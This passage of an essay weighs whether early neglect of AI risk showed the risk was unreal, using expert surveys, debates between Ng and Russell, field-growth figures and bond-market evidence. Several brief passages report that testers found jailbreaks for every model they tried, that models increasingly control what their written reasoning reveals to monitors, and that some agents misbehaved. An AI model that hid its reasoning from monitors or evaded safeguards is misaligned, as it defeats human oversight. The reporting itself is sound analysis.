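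In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about both a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One of the panel's three subgroups reviewed these fears and suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention back to shorter-term problems.

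This was a considered rejection by well-qualified people and the best evidence the sceptics had. Someone who knew of it in 2010 should have given the risk a lower probability than someone who believed no AI researcher had thought about it. But 25 people who discuss a question for months and issue a joint view don't provide 25 independent judgments. The interim report also gives the panel's conclusion without the arguments for it, so outsiders couldn't check the reasoning. It traces the fear of losing control mainly to novels, films and futurists, and doesn't discuss badly specified objectives, which were central to the Singularity Institute's case.

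The panel's members broadly agreed that it would be useful to have better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. Some also wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was and what it might involve. A donor who paid for such work in 2010 would have been following part of the panel's advice.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the mood in 2009 favoured careful study without urgency. Panel members had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers were beginning to see and hear after more than 50 years of attempts. The panel may therefore have judged the pace of progress sensibly on the evidence it had, but its judgment was already out of date for donors who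 relied on it in 2014.

### Did researchers think the risk was unreal?

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced that study's origins to the AAAI panel. The study's 2016 report on life in 2030 described superhuman robots as probably not even possible. Russell complained that the report offered no argument or evidence for this. He said he had never before seen serious AI researchers publicly deny that their field could achieve its own goal.

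*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from about 1972 in which Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half considered it negligible and most of the rest considered it substantial. The idea was therefore not new to the field, and not everyone rejected it.

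Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effects would be if that happened.

| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance | Average probability of a bad outcome | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
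| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% comes largely from the first two groups, whose members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised and were more likely to reply. The most-cited authors who replied put the chance that such machines would lead to an existential catastrophe at 8% on average. Their estimate is more relevant to the inference from neglect, because these were the leading researchers whose silence people took as a sign that the risk was not real.

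Only 29 of the 100 people Müller and Bostrom surveyed replied, and the sceptics may have been less willing to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These three did not expect capable machines unusually late, but they are too few to rule out a bias.

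In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The median respondent thought that if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people, there was a 10% chance that the long-run effects would be bad and another 5% chance that they would be extremely bad, as in human extinction.

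To reduce bias, Grace and colleagues left the survey's topic out of the invitation. They then compared respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied. The two groups came from similar parts of the world, but respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less experience (8.6 years in the field against 11.1).

The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Respondents judged whether the argument pointed to an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem now, compared with other problems in the field.

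| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now, compared with other problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | The same | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Only 11% of respondents said the problem was not real, and 70% thought it was at least moderately important. Yet 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems. Many respondents must therefore have accepted that the problem was real but thought other work was more valuable at that point.

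The same researchers might have answered differently in 2010. When they answered, they had just read a respected colleague's case for concern, and *Superintelligence* had been out for almost two years. But the answers suggest that AI researchers had not avoided the problem because of a powerful objection that most of them knew and outsiders didn't. If they had, we would expect far more than 11% to reject the problem even after reading Russell's argument.

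### Was it too far away to worry about?

Ng gave the best-known version of this view. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but that working on them wasn't productive yet. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees studying the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

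Ng's reasons were about timing and usefulness, and he accepted that some future AI might be dangerous. A commenter on the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* pointed out that saying you don't know how to work productively on a problem is different from saying the problem isn't worth solving. Another comment summarised a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI wasn't near, but that important issues would arise when it was, and that people should be discussing them.

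Ng's colleagues mostly expected capable machines much sooner than he did. The combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. These dates are unreliable, because when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question about automating every occupation, the answer for a 50% chance was 122 years. Müller and Bostrom warned that AI forecasts are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years from whenever they are made. But this uncertainty also makes it harder to be confident that the danger is centuries away.

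Etzioni also asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows of the AAAI replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that experts didn't see AI as a threat to humanity.

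Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked respondents about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They said the same reasoning would let us ignore the worst effects of climate change. They added that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Etzioni answered that he and his critics still disagreed about many details and that time would tell.

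Russell answered Ng's comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years to act, since we can't say in advance how long it would take to deflect it. He also thought the comparison to Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and universities were spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

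Russell's point about lead times, combined with the 2016 forecast, implies that if learning to control such machines would take 45 years, researchers who started in 2016 had only an even chance of finishing in time. If it would take five years, most of the work could have waited. Nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth, and that uncertainty favoured starting at least a small effort straight away.

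Russell often gave another example of how quickly a distant danger can become imminent. On the website Edge, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in September 1933 that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, but Russell chose it in hindsight. The scientists who dismissed room-temperature fusion in 1989 were just as confident as Rutherford, and they appear to have been right.

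### Could anyone do anything useful yet?

Distance in time matters partly because it makes useful work harder. Nobody can test a safety method on a machine that doesn't exist, and whoever builds the machine will know far more about it than people guessing its design decades earlier. This was the sceptics' best argument, and it applied especially to the Singularity Institute, which was trying to develop a theory for systems of an unknown kind.

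Tallinn, who supported the institute, conceded part of the point in 2011. He hoped for devices such as "tripwires", which would shut a system down if it behaved unexpectedly, but admitted that there was a gap of unknown length before anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this gap was what worried him.

Researchers didn't agree about what kind of system to prepare for. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to highly capable machines, 48% of respondents picked cognitive science, 40% picked artificial neural networks, and 33% picked methods that were still completely unknown (they could choose more than one). Selman recalled that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before deep learning succeeded, and that the field hadn't foreseen its success. AI Impacts notes that MIRI's technical research put little emphasis on deep learning. A donor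 in 2010 therefore had good reason to fear that early theory would rest on wrong assumptions about the technology.

This was a reason to doubt one research programme, however, and some safety work didn't depend on guessing the design of a superintelligence. On Edge, Russell argued that household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share many human values. He proposed starting from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. In slides for the Future of Life Institute, he acknowledged that people are inconsistent and that values differ between cultures, but pointed to the enormous amount of evidence about human behaviour to learn from. Researchers could test this kind of work on existing machines to see whether it was failing.

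Some useful work involved no technical theory. Bostrom's book brought AI researchers arguments that many of them hadn't heard, and Karnofsky saw its effect on the field within months. If the main obstacle in 2012 was that few researchers had engaged with the question, getting them to do so was worth funding even if every existing theory was useless.

The 2016 survey gives little support to the idea that researchers considered the problem hopeless. When Grace and colleagues asked how hard it was compared with other problems in the field, 42% said about as hard, 33% said harder and 26% said easier. The survey also found that 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted it to give less.

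There was also less safety research than these opinions would suggest. About 8% of respondents thought work on Russell's problem was more valuable than work on other problems in the field. If the researchers who didn't reply held similar views, that would be roughly 137 of the 1,634 people Grace and colleagues contacted. Yet by Farquhar's estimates, MIRI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had only around a dozen full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. University researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute would add to that number, and some of the 137 may have lacked the right skills. But much of the gap probably existed because people who thought the work was worth doing had no job, grant or respectable place to publish that would let them do it.

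## What later attention and market prices show about that neglect

If AI researchers neglected AI risk before 2015 because they knew it wasn't real, we would expect most people who examined it later to reach the same conclusion. If they neglected it because the danger seemed remote, or because nobody would pay them to work on it, we would expect many of them to take it up once AI improved and money arrived. Many people did take it up, although a field can also grow because it is fashionable.

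### A field of about 1,100 people

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 McAleese had counted about 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, so the total grew by roughly 40% a year. Policy growth sped up around 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though a straight line also fits the figures from 2010 to 2025 well.

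Governments also began working on AI safety. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. UK AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In 2026 it announced a joint statement with Germany and a closer partnership with a similar institute in Australia.

Spending is harder to measure. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference compiled from other people's estimates, puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024. That is 63 to 74 times Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2014, and it excludes spending by governments and AI companies.

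The growth in staff supports the idea that a shortage of jobs and grants had kept people out, because people filled posts when they appeared. But people will take well-paid jobs in a fashionable field whatever they think of it. ChatGPT also showed the public how fast AI was improving, which would probably have caused a surge of interest in its dangers whether they were large or small. The field's growth is therefore very weak evidence about whether the risk is real.

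Surveys are better evidence on that question. In 2022, 738 machine learning researchers answered an updated version of the 2016 survey. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that the median respondent saw a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The largest survey of this kind, Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

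The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016. We can't conclude that concern has doubled since then, because the surveys asked different questions. But it is now very hard to argue that experts had decided the risk was unreal and outsiders just hadn't heard about it. The surveys don't prove that the risk is real, since respondents were guessing about an unprecedented event and some may have been influenced by the mood around them.

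### Did useful work turn out to be possible?

A risk can be real even if nobody can reduce it, so tractability is a separate question, and the record on it is mixed. Safeguards against misuse have measurably improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Safeguards that stop people from misusing a model may also do little to stop a model from pursuing goals of its own, which was what the Singularity Institute feared.

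The latest evidence on that problem is less encouraging. Developers now deploy AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, so Karnofsky's early hope that advanced AI would remain a tool has not come true. Developers commonly use another AI to catch misbehavior by reading an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and mentions recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, one of them during the institute's own tests. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitors depend on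 were weakening faster than the team had expected.

Work from before 2015 probably didn't help much with this, at least directly. Nobody in 2010 could have studied how to monitor the written reasoning of a language model, because no such model existed. The sceptics had predicted as much, and Karnofsky's expectation that most of the Singularity Institute's theory would prove irrelevant looks reasonable in hindsight. But if reading a model's reasoning stops working within a few years, people who waited for the right kind of machine will have had very little time to use it.

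Some of the early ideas are closer to current practice. Developers train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Like the inverse reinforcement learning that Russell recommended, this lets a machine learn what people want from evidence, so nobody has to write the objective down. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017.

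That example also supports a more serious criticism, that safety work sped up the technology it was meant to make safe. Human feedback made chatbots useful enough to sell. Warnings about superintelligence also drew attention to how powerful it might be, and some of OpenAI's founders, including Musk, started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others would build. If these effects were large, the early work may have done harm, and V for at least some of it was negative.

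The usual reply is that companies had strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable, so the technology would have arrived even without the people who worried about it, only somewhat later and with fewer people prepared for it. Nobody can test this directly, and I know of no measurement that would settle how much later it would have arrived.

The neglect is evidence of this danger only if the danger was why people stayed away. Karnofsky raised a version of it in 2012, but Ng, Etzioni, LeCun and Littman gave quite different reasons for not worrying, so their absence doesn't suggest that the work would backfire.

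### Reading forecasts from interest rates

Unlike AI researchers, bond traders have a financial reason to get the question right, which suggests a much more literal version of the argument from efficient markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. They defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected it soon. Rates were low, so either transformative AI was not near or the market was badly wrong.

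The argument starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate r:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth rate of the economy, σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, a common benchmark for what transformative AI might bring, gives a real rate of 31%.

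Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year. Someone who lends $10 has only a 50% chance of being repaid, so they will want $20 back, which is an interest rate of 100%. Low rates are therefore evidence against both the hopeful and the fearful forecasts, but we can't use rates to determine which of the two investors expect. In Chow and colleagues' model, raising the chance that transformative AI would be fatal from 0% to 100% raised the 30-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

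The timing made much more difference:

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

At the end of 2022, the actual rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that market prices were strongly inconsistent with the shortest forecasts and showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI even within 30 to 50 years.

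The table also shows that a low rate can rule out little. A 10% chance by 2043 would add half a percentage point, while the 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, war and monetary policy. Bond prices in 2014 therefore could not have shown whether investors shared a donor's belief that there was a 10% chance of dangerous AI within a couple of decades.

### Could a trader profit from being right?

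Prices reflect what traders know only if traders can profit by acting on it. Chow and colleagues calculated that a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds, then about $17 trillion, by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Counting only bonds with more than ten years to maturity, they estimated that investors who bet on the rise in advance could gain roughly $1 trillion.

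One objection is that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Betting on a boom has a milder version of this problem, since the trader wins money when abundance has made it worth least. Chow and colleagues answered that the trade pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before AI transforms anything. It would never pay off only if catastrophe came too suddenly for prices to adjust. They added that someone who expects disaster can borrow now and spend the money, for instance on AI safety, and that this works even if prices never adjust.

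These answers are good for short forecasts, but they leave gaps. Few people can borrow for 30 years at anything like the government's rate, and anyone who borrows heavily and survives has to repay. A trader who bets years too early can also run out of money before the bet pays off, like the one in Shleifer and Vishny's example. An investor who bet on higher real rates at the end of 2022 has done well. By August 2026 the 30-year rate had risen by about 1.4 points, though not necessarily because of AI. That rise was enough to cut the price of a fund of very long inflation-linked bonds by about 28%, before interest and trading costs.

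Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper also examined whether the equation describes real investors. It found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and tests using forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. There was almost no direct evidence about extinction. The closest evidence came from individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

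Inequality could break the link between growth and interest rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), modelled an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that AI may enrich people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds lose income and save more. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, replying that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who would be getting richer. The two sides disagree about who sets the price of a government bond. If Maresca is right, low rates are poor evidence that investors have dismissed transformative AI.

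### What bonds did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested investors' beliefs more directly. They measured how yields on US government bonds (the interest rates implied by the bonds' prices) changed in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should have shown no systematic change if investors ignored AI, but according to the equation they should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner.

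Yields fell. For some maturities, the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks after the release. Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, changed around each release date. For 17 releases, forecasters moved the year in which they expected general AI earlier, and for the other 13 they moved it later. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

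To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. After they allowed for the number of bonds tested, changes as extreme as those around the faster-progress releases occurred less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, and 4% of the time in a window of 30. A different test, which didn't assume that release dates were random, gave 3% and 12% for the same two windows. They still found falls when they dropped any three releases.

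There are still reasons for caution. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, mostly didn't respond to the releases, which is odd if they were changing investors' minds about AI. And *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by the economist Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

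It is also unclear what the fall means. In the simplest model, it implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for faster AI progress to do either, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including Maresca's. AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain, or faster growth may make US government debt safer. The debt explanation fits the data less well, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved.

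Bonds seem to have moved, which matters more for the inference from neglect than the direction they moved in. The movement suggests that investors have noticed the possibility of transformative AI and take it seriously. It also weakens the argument from low rates, because if good news about AI lowers yields, a low yield can't be a sign that investors expect nothing from AI.

### Interest rates in 2026

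Rates have since risen substantially. In March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, reported 3.02% on 20 August. The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in 10-year rates between February and September came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

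The 30-year real rate has risen by about 1.4 points since the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a rise of that size would correspond to a somewhat more than 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 if AI were its only cause. But the model also predicts a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and the actual rate is barely above that, which would imply almost no chance. These two estimates are too far apart for the model to settle an argument about AI safety.

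Halperin attributes most of the rise in interest rates since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation rather than to AI. He adds that corporate borrowing to build data centres is probably raising rates too, and would do so even if lenders expected AI to be only a profitable new industry. He still thinks rates rule out any confident market expectation of 30% growth within the next five or ten years, but that an expected rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect. That seems fair if his equation holds, but much less certain if Maresca's model is more accurate.

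Even if the bond market were perfectly reliable, donors could use it only to judge when advanced AI would arrive. Bond prices could support Ng's view that the problem was far off, but they couldn't show whether advanced AI would be dangerous or whether research could make it safer.

### Neglected compared with what?

AI safety is no longer neglected by the standards of philanthropy. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, its neglectedness score fell from about 9.5 in 2014 to a little under 6 in 2024, a drop almost large enough to decide a comparison between two causes. Philanthropists now give AI safety about ten times what they gave to reducing lead exposure before 2024. Under the formula V/F, an extra dollar in 2024 did as much good as one in 2014 only if V rose about 70-fold. V may well have risen, because researchers can now test their ideas on real systems and the benefits would come sooner,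 but nobody has shown that it rose that much.

The field is still tiny compared with the effort to build AI. Halperin mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, enough to cover philanthropic funding at its 2024 level for more than 200 years. V/F depends on what the cause receives, not on what others spend elsewhere, so this comparison doesn't by itself make an extra dollar more valuable. The comparison matters if more powerful systems need more safety work. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* suggests that they do, and says the gap is "growing fast".

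Neglect is now only weak evidence against AI safety as a whole, because so many people have examined the cause and decided to work on it. But it is stronger evidence than before against particular projects within the field. In 2010, an unfunded proposal for AI safety research had probably never reached anyone able to judge it. Today, foundations, companies and a government institute may have seen it, so their failure to fund it is stronger evidence against it. But they may have followed one another's decisions, so a researcher with an unpopular idea should find out how many of them judged it independently.
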